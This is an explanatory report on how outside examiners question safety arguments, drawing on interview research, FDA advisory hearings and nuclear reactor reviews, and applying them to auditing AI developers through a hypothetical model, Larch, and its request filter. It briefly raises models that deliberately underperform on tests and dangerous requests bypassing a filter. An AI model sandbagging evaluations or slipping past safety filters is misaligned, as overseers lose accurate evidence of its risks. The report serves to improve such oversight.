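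In one version of the experiment, the person answering secretly used a random rule to choose many of the answers. The interviewers did not notice, and were as confident in their impressions as interviewers who had received real answers. People can apparently form a coherent impression of someone from random answers, and then give it some of the weight that the grades deserve. Watching a random interview instead of conducting it did little to prevent this. Another group said they would prefer even a random interview to none.

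This result is the most worrying one for anyone who wants to audit AI companies by interviewing them. An examiner could meet an impressive team and become more confident in a safety case without having learned anything about it. But the students' previous grades were unusually good evidence, and the interviews weren't filling a particular gap in it. The Larch case, by contrast, contains no evidence that every request reaches the filter, so asking about this can supply information the document lacks. The danger is greatest where the records already settle the matter, for example when a test has failed and the team has a persuasive explanation.

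Research on hiring suggests that how well interviewers judge applicants depends on the kind of interview. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewers rate each answer on a set scale. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier reviews had adjusted their figures upward too much, and arrived at 0.42 and 0.19. Squaring these later figures shows that the ratings account for about 18% of the differences in job performance for structured interviews and 4% for unstructured ones.

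### How far this applies to AI developers

No one in these studies was defending a safety case. Earnings calls come closest in some respects, because the managers are senior, the stakes are real and the questioners know the industry. But the calls are public and short, and securities law restricts what managers can say. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement and can spend days on one topic may learn more than an analyst. The studies of calls mostly measured how much managers disclosed or how markets reacted, and did not check whether each answer was true.

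In the experiments with auditors and mock suspects, the researchers knew the facts, so they could tell which answers were selective or false. But the participants were acting and could not lose their jobs. Real employees might be more guarded. They would also have weeks to prepare with colleagues and lawyers, so they would be harder to surprise than participants in a laboratory.

Hiring researchers can learn which interviews predict performance by checking how well thousands of new employees work after a year. Safety reviewers lack comparable feedback because catastrophes are rare, and a model that causes none may still be unsafe. Evaluators could get some of this feedback by practising on invented safety cases with known faults, defended by people who have worked at AI companies. They could then count how many faults each style of questioning exposes and how many sound claims it leads them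 to reject.

A confident impression is a poor guide to the truth. This finding probably carries over best to questioning AI developers, because it has appeared among students, police trainees and many other groups. The exact sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, so it would be a mistake to expect an AI evaluator to miss one fact in four because of an e-mail, or a surprise question to catch 80% of liars.

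### Rules for the examiner

For the claim that Larch's filter checks every request, these results support the following procedure.

1. Before the meeting, the examiner writes down how likely the claim is to be true, judging only from the documents. She also fixes her opening questions and decides what a good answer to each would contain. The company does not see them.
2. She obtains the logs for an hour of her choice and studies them without saying what she has found.
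3. She questions the operator, the experimenter and someone from another department separately. Each gets the same opening questions and draws the route of a request. Follow-up questions depend on the answers.
4. A colleague who was not in the room scores the transcript, one answer at a time, for whether it addresses the question. Voice and manner do not count.
5. She shows the staff any record that conflicts with their answers, listens to their explanations and checks those too. Then she revises her estimate and notes which fact changed it.

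The first and last steps guard against the mistake Dana's students made. If the examiner's estimate rises from 70% to 90% and the only reason she can write down is that the team seemed competent, she should put it back to 70%.

A developer that answers voluntarily may see withheld evidence as a trap, resent it, and offer less the next time. The examiner can reduce this risk by announcing at the start that she will compare answers with records, without saying which ones. She can also withhold evidence only for claims that could be disproved with logs, and simply ask about the rest.

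If she has time for only one of these steps beyond reading the documents, she should check the records, because separate interviews and surprise questions work best against people who know the truth and are hiding it.

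## Drug approval panels and public hearings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has questioned companies in public about their products for decades. Its own scientists review every application to sell a new drug. For difficult decisions, the agency can also convene an advisory committee of outside experts, whose vote is not binding. A 1972 law created the committees in their current form, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks to Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Almost all the papers, transcripts and votes are public, so researchers can compare what a panel recommended with what the agency did.

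### From briefing papers to decision

On 29 July 2026, an FDA advisory panel considered deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disorder. The FDA had rejected the therapy a year earlier. The draft agenda, FDA's *78th Meeting of the Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee* (2026), gives the time for each step of the meeting.

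1. The FDA chooses the members. Permanent members usually serve for several years, and temporary members join a single meeting because of their expertise. This committee had only four permanent members, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*, so the FDA had to fill most of the seats for the occasion.
2. The company and the FDA each publish a briefing paper shortly before the meeting.
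3. The company presents its case. Capricor had 55 minutes for eight speakers, three of them from hospitals and universities.
4. Members put clarifying questions to the company for 15 minutes.
5. Patients, relatives and other members of the public speak for 90 minutes.
6. The FDA's reviewers present their own analysis for 55 minutes and take questions for 15.
7. Members discuss the FDA's questions for 90 minutes, vote, and explain their votes.
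8. The FDA makes its decision, often weeks or months later.

More commonly, the agency presents before the public session. In this case, families spoke before the reviewers had explained their doubts.

The agenda set aside only fifteen minutes for questions and the company's answers. That is 75 seconds for each of the twelve members who voted on deramiocel, although a chair can allow more questions during the discussion. By comparison, METR spent three weeks exchanging messages with Anthropic about one risk report. A hearing is therefore a poor way to pursue a long chain of follow-up questions. But the company has to answer in public, in front of agency scientists who have analysed the same data and can contradict its answers.

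Capricor and the FDA disagreed about the statistical analysis plan, in which a company sets out how it will analyse a trial, ideally before seeing any results. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, explains that Capricor switched its main measure from absolute to percentage change, and made key changes after the last patient's last visit. The FDA's reviewers used a version of the plan from before the first visit and found no statistically significant benefit. Capricor replied that it had sent the agency later versions and heard no objection.

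Barrie (2026), in *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor's DMD cell therapy amid data dispute*, reports that disagreements over the FDA's briefing paper dominated the build-up to the advisory committee's hearing. In the discussion, members said the result seemed to depend on how Capricor had handled data from a few patients, and they called the data fragile. They voted 9–3 that the company had not shown substantial evidence of effectiveness.

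In November the FDA rejected deramiocel again and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). The alleged violations included late changes to the analysis plan and breaches of blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is getting the treatment. In July the reviewers had warned only that side effects might have revealed who was getting it. A panel can judge whether a known weakness matters, but it is unlikely to find out in fifteen minutes whether somebody broke the rules.

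### How often the agency follows the vote

In 2019 Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross published a study of 376 FDA committee meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which panels voted on drugs and other medical products. The agency acted against the panel's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the panel.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 88% of the 298 votes that could be matched to a later action. For votes on whether to approve a new drug, how often the FDA followed the vote depends on when this is measured.

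| When Daval and colleagues checked | Approved after a "yes" vote | Not approved after a "no" vote | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) | 86% |
| 30 November 2022, without votes that a later panel replaced | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 88% |

A year after the panels voted, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often. It later approved many drugs that panels had voted against, typically about two years after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence. It rarely asked a panel to review a drug again. In eight cases it held a second vote, and the second panel favoured and the FDA approved all eight drugs.

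High agreement does not show that panels tell the agency anything new. The panels and the FDA agreed 86% of the time after one year, compared with about 55% if each had decided at random but said yes as often as it actually did. We would expect agreement well above chance even if the hearings had no effect, because both sides read the same briefing papers. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the panel may persuade the agency, the panel may correctly predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants.

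Researchers would need a record of what the agency thought before the hearing to tell these explanations apart, like the preliminary reports of British thesis examiners. The FDA seldom provides such a record, but one of its July 2026 hearings comes close.

#### A panel that seems to have changed the decision

The day after the Capricor hearing, the same committee considered RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma. The FDA had rejected it in July 2025 and April 2026. Every patient in the main trial had received RP1 together with nivolumab, an existing cancer drug, so the agency could not tell which drug had shrunk the tumours. Replimune reported that 33.6% of patients had responded. The FDA's reviewers, using stricter rules, put the figure at 15.7%.

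The panel voted 10–3 in favour, and the FDA approved the drug a week later. Panel members largely accepted the reviewers' criticisms of the trial, but thought the drug was good enough given that patients had few options and a larger trial was well under way. The response rate in the approved prescribing information was 24.2%, well above the figure the agency's reviewers had presented. Rao concludes that the panel and the patients who spoke appear to have swayed the agency.

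If so, the hearing changed the decision without revealing any new fact about RP1. The panel made a different judgement about how much uncertainty dying patients should accept. It is reasonable to ask outsiders that question, but answering it is different from finding a fault in the evidence. The agency had also changed its leaders between the second rejection and the hearing, so it may already have been inclined to approve.

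### Who votes and how

The FDA can influence a hearing by choosing the temporary members. BioCentury's *FDA built advisory committee around Replimune controversies* (2026) reports that for RP1 the agency recruited people with experience in melanoma, trial design and radiology, the subjects in dispute. This is sensible, but an agency could use the same power to get a result it wanted. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers know little about the role temporary members play in the agency's decisions.

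#### Financial ties

Specialists in a disease have often worked for companies that make drugs for it. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues found that at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made the results somewhat less favourable to the drugs, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting the researchers could test.

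Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of nearly 1,400 panel members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. Companies may hire experts who already like their drugs, so the figures do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, but a panel would be less independent either way.

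In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, moved to stop employees of drug companies from serving on the agency's advisory committees wherever the law allowed. This had little effect on the committees' votes, because industry representatives on drug panels take part in the discussion but don't vote.

A July 2026 FDA hearing on whether to ease restrictions on several peptides raised a more serious problem, possible conflicts of interest on the panel. The peptides are unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the panel included experts who promote them, as Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel narrowly recommended wider use of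 four peptides despite a lack of good evidence that they were safe or worked, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. A few members with an interest in the outcome can decide a vote that close.

#### Voting all at once

Members of FDA panels once voted aloud, one after another. In the late 2000s the agency switched to simultaneous voting because it worried that early votes might influence later ones. Members now enter their votes, see the result, and then explain their choices.

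A model shows why voting order can matter. Suppose each of eleven members, judging alone, would be right 70% of the time. If they all vote at once, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. If they vote in turn, and everyone joins the leading side once it is two votes ahead, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If the first two members are both wrong, the rest follow them, so a unanimous vote may reflect the opinions of only two people.

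Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used the old sequential votes to estimate how often members voted against their own assessment because earlier votes pointed the other way. They concluded that about half the members were willing to do this, and that roughly 9% of votes were of this kind. Simultaneous voting prevents this, but members have still heard each other argue all day. Someone who speaks first and confidently can have much the same effect as someone who votes first.

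A yes-or-no vote also hides how sure panel members are. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for members of the cancer drugs panel who said they had struggled to decide. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, once suggested that panels might do better to deliberate without voting. A panel reviewing an AI model could instead publish its members' probability estimates from before and after the hearing, which would show how unsure they were.

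The wording of the question also matters. Daval and colleagues found that it varied substantially between meetings, even when the decision was the same. Panelists may answer differently when asked whether to approve a drug than when asked whether to delay approval until a trial finishes. An AI developer would have a considerable advantage if it could write the panel's question about its own model.

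### What three hearings produced

#### A promise to withdraw a drug

In March 2022, an FDA panel voted 6–4 that Amylyx Pharmaceuticals had not shown that its drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) worked. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years. Amylyx had completed one fairly small trial, and a larger one, PHOENIX, was still running. In an unusual move, the FDA reconvened the panel in September.

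According to NeurologyLive's *FDA advisory committee votes recommend AMX0035 for treatment of ALS* (2022), the company offered further analyses of its existing trial data but no new data. The panel nevertheless voted 7–2 in favour of AMX0035, and the FDA approved the drug, later sold as Relyvrio, the same month.

The briefing papers covered the first trial, the new analyses and the plans for PHOENIX. During the hearing, Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, asked whether Amylyx would withdraw the drug if PHOENIX failed. Amylyx's two chief executives pledged to do so. Citeline's *Second Time's The Charm* reports that members who had switched to yes cited the pledge as one reason, along with the new analyses and the way the FDA had framed the lack of treatments. Nobody can tell how many would have switched without the pledge.

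The promise was valuable because the FDA's own power to withdraw an approval in such a case was weak. Pink Sheet's *Amylyx's ALS Pledge Vs. FDA's Obscure Withdrawal Authority* describes that power as rarely used and potentially slow. But the promise's wording left room for dispute. Manalac, in *Amylyx Sheds More Light on Relyvrio's Late-Stage Trial Failure in ALS*, quotes one of the chief executives describing the commitment as "we'll do what's right for patients". Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* describes the company as having "sort of" promised to withdraw the drug.

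In March 2024 Amylyx announced that Relyvrio had done no better than a placebo in the 664-patient PHOENIX trial. BioPharma Dive reported that the company's share price fell by more than 80% within days. In April Amylyx withdrew the drug, as it had promised, and laid off 70% of its staff.

This is the clearest case in which a spoken question produced a commitment that was not in the documents. The pledge also helped persuade some members to recommend the drug, though it was not evidence that the drug worked, and patients took an ineffective drug for about a year and a half. A promise to reverse a decision reduces the harm from a mistake, but it can also make people more willing to risk one.

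#### Missing data and allegations of misconduct

On 4 June 2024 an FDA advisory panel considered MDMA combined with psychotherapy as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The applicant, Lykos Therapeutics, had run two trials with impressive results. Members voted 9–2 that the evidence did not show the treatment was effective and 10–1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA rejected the application in August.

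The agency's briefing paper had already identified the main scientific problems. Most participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA, so their hopes might have affected the results. Researchers had also not recorded effects such as euphoria as adverse events because they considered those effects positive or neutral. This left a gap in the evidence about whether people might abuse the drug.

Former participants and outside critics raised other concerns. They alleged that therapists had encouraged favourable reports and discouraged people from mentioning harm. A therapist in an earlier trial was also known to have committed sexual misconduct. A nonprofit that assesses the value of new treatments had published many of these allegations that spring. In the public session, some speakers put the allegations directly to the panel, and others described how the therapy had helped them.

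The hearing put scattered complaints on the public record and let panel members ask the company about them. It could not establish which were true, because that would have required interviewing participants and therapists and inspecting the trial records. The public session may be most useful as a source of leads, since people harmed by a product know things that neither the company nor its regulator has written down. An AI hearing could invite contractors and former staff for the same reason.

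#### Objections that the agency overrode

In November 2020 a panel examined Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed certain to fail, then reported that further data from one of them showed a benefit. When the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

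The problem was already described in the panel's briefing paper, which the FDA had written jointly with Biogen. Most of the paper favoured the drug, but an appendix by one of the agency's statisticians argued that the two trials conflicted and that the evidence was too weak. The panel contributed an independent judgement on this disagreement. After questioning both sides, its members found the statistician's objection stronger than the agency's case for the drug.

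The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used a different argument, that the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the panel to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

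This hearing did not change the agency's decision, but it let everyone see that the agency had overruled its advisers and changed its reasoning afterwards. If an AI developer overrode a private review, outsiders might never learn of it. A developer that answers an objection by switching to a new argument should have to defend that argument before the same examiners.

### Why the FDA almost stopped, and why it resumed

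The FDA was already using its panels less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. They also cite an earlier study in which the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a panel fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that they took a tremendous amount of work. He argued that they were mainly useful for letting the public see how the agency worked, and that the FDA had begun to do this by publishing its rejection letters. He wanted panels to focus on questions that affect many companies, such as how to measure whether a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy works.

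Critics replied that a letter cannot replace a hearing. Peter Lurie, who had by then served as an FDA associate commissioner, said that the agency seeks advice at a hearing before it makes a decision and uses a letter to explain the decision afterward. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, added that the letters contain the agency's thinking rather than the views that outside experts give at hearings. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch pointed out that panel members may ask questions that neither the company nor the FDA has thought of.

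Tidmarsh later appeared to soften his position, and he resigned in November 2025 during an investigation into his personal conduct. The agency held only seven panels that year, all in the earlier months, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It went against three of the seven (43%), compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. But if the true rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements would occur by chance in about 9% of years with seven panels.

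Makary also convened "expert panels" outside the usual system. One discussed hormone treatment for menopause, about which he had strong views. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a nonprofit health research centre and attended the meeting, said that the public could not review the materials or comment, and that he had packed the panel with people who agreed with him. Nobody at such a meeting has the task of disagreeing, even though it looks like a hearing.

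The FDA resumed panels on individual products on 1 May 2026, after a gap of about nine months. By the end of May, the agency had lost both Makary and Vinay Prasad, the official who had cancelled a hearing on Capricor's therapy in 2025. BioSpace reports that their temporary successors wanted more panels. On 30 September the FDA (2026) called its advisory committees a "cornerstone" of its process and began a national search for members.

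The revival may not last. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who oversaw it, resigned effective 4 December. No law requires the FDA to hold a hearing on most new drugs, so the practice depends heavily on who runs the agency. An AI company that invites questions voluntarily could stop just as easily.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

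In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed applying lessons from the FDA to the large AI models on which many other products depend. Developers would have to show a regulator that a model was safe enough before it could pass certain points in its development and release. The regulator could examine the evidence directly, would keep monitoring the model afterwards, and would receive funding from industry fees. The FDA already charges such fees and published its rates for the coming year in July 2026 (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026).

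Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a licence that depends on the developer's carrying out a minimum set of experiments. They argue that a simple copy would fit advanced AI poorly, for several reasons:

- It is hard to define the product. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but Larch's company could change its filter or connect Larch to new tools every week.
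- Nobody knows all the ways in which a model might cause harm, or how likely each is.
- Harm can spread far beyond the people who use the model.
- Different organisations may train a model, adapt it and sell it, so it is unclear which of them should answer for a given risk.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They think regulators could learn from other forms of AI regulation, and that better tests would remove some of the difficulties. Their objections apply more strongly to a licence than to a hearing, because a panel can question a developer about its model without the power to block it.

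But a hearing is much less useful without an agency that does its own analysis. The FDA's scientists obtain a company's data and analyze it themselves. They gave the Capricor and RP1 panels a version of the results that the companies would not have presented. A panel on Larch that received only the company's safety case would have to find all the faults by itself in a day. Before the hearing, an independent evaluator would need to spend weeks examining the logs and test results, then publish its own briefing paper. METR could have filled this role for several of Anthropic's reports.

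#### No standard trials

Drug trials follow conventions that everyone at a hearing understands, such as comparing a treatment with a placebo. The company also commits in advance to a plan for analysing the results, so Capricor's critics could point to the exact version of the plan that the company had abandoned.

AI developers have no common equivalent to the advance registration of drug trials. When Anthropic went back to the five employees who had rated Opus 4.6 most highly, it had no published plan to depart from. A developer could register its tests beforehand, along with the results that would count as a failure, and an examiner could then ask about every departure from the plan. This would not require a new law, and it would help readers of the documents as much as it would help a panel.

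#### Few independent experts

The FDA can draw on thousands of doctors and statisticians in universities and hospitals, but it still struggles to find the right ones for its advisory committees. Peter Pitts, who once ran those committees, told BioSpace that filling every seat is different from filling each one with the right person. The pool of AI experts is far smaller, and developers and evaluators both hire from it.

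Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a panel should above all avoid people tied only to the company it is examining. Experts with ties to several developers may be less likely to favour any one of them, but they could still share an interest in light regulation. Some seats could go to people without AI expertise who are good at finding gaps in evidence, such as accident investigators and statisticians. Nuclear regulators, who also rely on expert panels, face a similar shortage of independent specialists.

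#### Secret evidence

US law requires FDA committees to meet in public except in unusual circumstances. In a study of 409 meetings, Daval and colleagues could not categorise two because they were closed. The discussion excludes companies' trade secrets but usually includes the trial results, which matter most.

With AI, the most important evidence, such as the weak spots of Larch's filter, may be dangerous to publish. The panel could question the company in a closed session, then ask in public about whatever is safe to discuss. It should say which of its conclusions depend on secret evidence, as METR did after its stay at Anthropic. The public would still have to trust the panel, but could watch the company answer some of its questions.

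#### Fast releases

In the study by Daval and colleagues, the median time from a positive vote to FDA approval was 74 days. Companies and the agency also need months to prepare for a hearing. Even METR's much quicker review of the Opus 4.6 report ended after the model's release. A hearing on the FDA's schedule might end after the developer has moved on to a stronger model.

Tidmarsh's proposal makes more sense for AI than it did for drugs. A panel could spend a day on a question that affects every developer, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on tests, and its advice would remain useful after the next release. These general discussions should not entirely replace hearings on individual models, because they would not reveal, for example, that one company's contractors skip its filter. Panels could examine the few releases that raise new dangers, and an evaluator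 could question developers about the rest.

The Amylyx question would be worth repeating for those few. A panel member could ask Larch's chief executive what the company will do if it finds that any dangerous request has bypassed the filter. A useful answer would name the event, the action and a deadline, such as closing the route within an hour and telling the evaluator within a day. The panel should treat this promise as a reason to expect a faster response, but not as evidence that the filter works. The promise would have little value if the company had already published Larch's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

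## Expert questioning of safety cases in nuclear power and military aviation

Engineers in nuclear power and military aviation have defended written safety arguments before outside experts for decades. In 2020 an American committee pursued a danger in a new reactor that its designers and the government's reviewers had not fully analyzed. In 2004 the people who should have questioned the safety case for a British military aircraft accepted it with many hazards unresolved. Two years later, one of the aircraft caught fire, killing all fourteen people on board.

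### A committee that the law requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. A company seeking approval for a reactor design submits a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case, and NRC staff evaluate it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside specialists, questions both the company and the staff.

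Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a legal requirement in 1957, after the government had approved a reactor near Detroit despite the committee's doubts and withheld the committee's report. The committee must report on the safety of each new reactor design, whereas the FDA can usually decide whether to convene an advisory panel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may reject the committee's advice but has to receive it in public.

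Meetings are open except when companies discuss trade secrets, and the NRC publishes the transcripts. In one transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards NuScale Subcommittee* (2020), the chair explains that the committee takes positions only in its published letters. Members can therefore think aloud and contradict each other without committing their colleagues. In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to cut the committee to the legal minimum, so the law protects it only partly.

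### The boron problem

At the end of 2016, NuScale Power applied for approval of a small reactor that could cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without pumps, electricity or operator action. Water heats up in the core, rises through a tall chimney called the riser, and spills over the top. It then cools and sinks back to the bottom of the core through the surrounding space, called the downcomer.

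The water contains boron, which limits the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. When the water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind, like salt in a pan. An accident could separate the boron from the water.

1. The water level falls below the top of the riser, and the normal circulation stops.
2. Water boils in the core. The steam condenses on cooler surfaces and collects in the downcomer as almost pure water.
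3. The core now has plenty of boron and stays shut down, while the downcomer has very little.
4. Operators refill the reactor, or the flow restarts for some other reason, and the diluted water enters the core. The chain reaction could then restart fast enough to damage the fuel.

NuScale had written that "no credible mechanism for recriticality", a restart of the chain reaction, "due to boron dilution exists". The NRC's staff challenged this in writing and pointed out that diluted water could gather in the steel containment around the reactor and flow back in. NuScale answered with calculations showing that boron in the core would stay above its starting level for the full 72 hours. On more realistic assumptions, it would reach two to three times that level.

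This was a reasonable answer about the core during the emergency, but it did not cover the recovery. NuScale left recovery procedures to whichever company eventually ran a plant. By December 2019 the staff had completed evaluations with no open items.

### What the committee asked

The committee had begun by reviewing the application chapter by chapter. In September 2019 it chose five subjects that cut across the chapters, including boron dilution, according to ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020). Refilling the reactor involves physics, cooling, operating procedures and risk estimates, so a reviewer of any one of those chapters could easily assume that a colleague had dealt with it.

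José March-Leuba led the committee's questions on boron. At a meeting on 2 March 2020, he said his concern was the diluted water in the downcomer and what would happen when the flow resumed. NuScale's Meghan McCloskey disclosed that, after the previous week's discussions and while preparing for the meeting, the company had opened an internal report on whether its analysis had left out scenarios. NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* dates the internal report to 27 February and says it followed committee meetings about the downcomer.

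March-Leuba asked what the committee would see of NuScale's investigation. NuScale had nothing in writing yet and said that the NRC's staff could inspect its files, which the committee had no power to do. He then suggested scenarios for NuScale to examine. In one, a small leak leaves a high level of water in the containment, and when the emergency valves finally open, this water pushes the diluted water into the core. In April, NuScale told the committee that a small leak was probably the worst case.

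At the same meeting, members tested the company's wording. A slide said that an extra boron system would not make the reactor safer, but NuScale's Ben Bristol, who presented it, said only that the reactor did not need one to be safe. "I agree with what you said, not with what you wrote," March-Leuba told him. Another member, Joy Rempe, argued the company's side, objecting that extra equipment might bring risks of its own.

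Members sometimes accepted an explanation without a calculation. They asked whether a control rod shot out of the reactor could pierce the containment. NuScale had no documented analysis, but explained that the top of its containment was about five inches thick and stronger than the shields that protect older plants. March-Leuba accepted this and said he would put it in the draft letter. He was less willing to accept a judgement about how diluted water would move, because nobody could check it by comparing the thickness of steel parts.

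### What changed

NuScale had estimated the chance of core damage at three in ten billion per module per year, over 300,000 times lower than the NRC's benchmark. But its list of possible accidents left out boron dilution. ACRS wrote in its letter of 1 June, *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), that the company could not substantiate such large margins. The committee also declined to give a final verdict on the reactor's safety until the boron problem was resolved. The staff's reply to that point, in Nieh (2020), *NuScale Area of Focus*, was a single sentence acknowledging the committee's viewpoint.

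Meanwhile NuScale added holes partway up the riser, so that water with boron could flow into the downcomer even when the level was below the top of the riser. It also changed the conditions that trigger emergency cooling. At the April meeting, March-Leuba had objected to an earlier version of the fix because it needed ten valves to work without fail. He called these "10 single failure points", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*.

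The holes solved only part of the problem, because the water level falls below them once emergency cooling starts, and the water in the downcomer can then become dangerously dilute within a few hours. The committee raised this at its June meeting, and an NRC engineer, Shanlai Lu, began to calculate the possible consequences. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, concluded that if operators sprayed cold water into the top of the reactor, diluted water could replace all the water in the core within a minute. Lu formally refused to endorse parts of the staff's evaluation.

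Lu put the chance of core damage between one in three million and one in 30,000 per year, at least a thousand times NuScale's figure. The estimate multiplies three rough numbers:

- Emergency cooling starts at least once in a thousand years.
- The water contains enough boron for dilution to matter during a third of each fuel cycle.
- Operators make the wrong move between once in a thousand and once in a hundred times.

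Multiplying these gives at most one in 300,000, so the upper estimate holds only if emergency cooling starts about ten times as often as Lu's minimum. Lu's supervisor disputed the arithmetic and also argued that operators would have to take several deliberate steps to cause the accident, which no sensible procedure would tell them to do. NRC researchers had found that one of the scenarios might cause a sudden surge in power, but only in highly unlikely circumstances.

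On 29 July the committee recommended approval. It found reasonable assurance that companies could build and run the reactor without undue risk, but asked to review the plan for recovering from boron dilution before any company did so. It also disagreed with the staff's view that the risk estimate needed no update. The NRC excluded three unfinished parts of the design from final approval, including the steam generator tubes. Some committee members thought NuScale should have finished the work on the tubes before approval.

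The boron question stayed open even then. In October, March-Leuba's *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020) described three ways of refilling the reactor that, to his knowledge, nobody had fully analysed. He thought the analysis could reasonably wait until the rest of the plant had a detailed design, but that no plant should be licensed before then. Lu had suggested a system that would add boron without pumps or power. NuScale's later, more powerful version, which the NRC approved in May 2025, has such a system, in which solid boron dissolves into the returning water after emergency cooling starts.

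The questioning succeeded in that it prompted the company to search for missing scenarios and then change its design. It was also slow, since the committee held about forty meetings on NuScale between March 2016 and July 2020 and the decisive exchanges came in the last six months. The staff deserve some of the credit because they asked about diluted water first. The committee contributed by continuing to ask after the company had given a correct but incomplete answer.

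### Written questions in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation questions reactor designers mostly in writing. It grades its questions by seriousness, so a company knows which ones could prevent approval.

| Grade | What it means | What it might say about Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The regulator needs an explanation or a document, and implies no fault | Which version of the filter did you test? |
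| Observation | The regulator sees a possible shortfall, and the company has to plan work to resolve it | Show that the filter checks contractors' requests |
| Issue | A serious shortfall could prevent approval | You have no reliable record of which requests reach Larch |

The regulator publishes the observations and issues, and the company's plans for resolving them. During its assessment of Hitachi-GE's boiling-water reactor, which ended in December 2017 after more than four years, it sent over a thousand queries and dozens of observations but raised only two issues. One concerned the amount of radioactive material in the plant during normal operation, which the regulator had first raised as an observation and escalated when the company's answers fell short. The other concerned the company's risk estimates. Hitachi-GE resolved both before it received approval.

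Written questions can lead designers to change a design as well as a document. In 2009 the regulator raised an issue about the EPR, a French reactor, because the computers that ran the plant and those meant to protect it were so closely connected that a single fault might have disabled both. The designers added a backup safety system that did not use computers.

This method suits a large technical document because dozens of specialists can work at once and nobody has to answer from memory. It also gives the company time to polish each reply, as clients do when auditors question them by e-mail. METR already sorts its objections to Anthropic's reports into minor, significant and critical. The British system also specifies what happens next when an answer is inadequate, which matters more than the number of questions.

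### Sworn witnesses and cross-examination

Opponents of an American nuclear licence can request a hearing before a licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts. They must raise a specific objection, supported by facts or expert opinion, and show that the plant could affect them. Witnesses testify under oath. In the traditional form, each side can demand the other's documents and cross-examine its witnesses. Since 2004 most hearings have followed a shorter procedure in which the judges ask the questions, many of them proposed by the parties.

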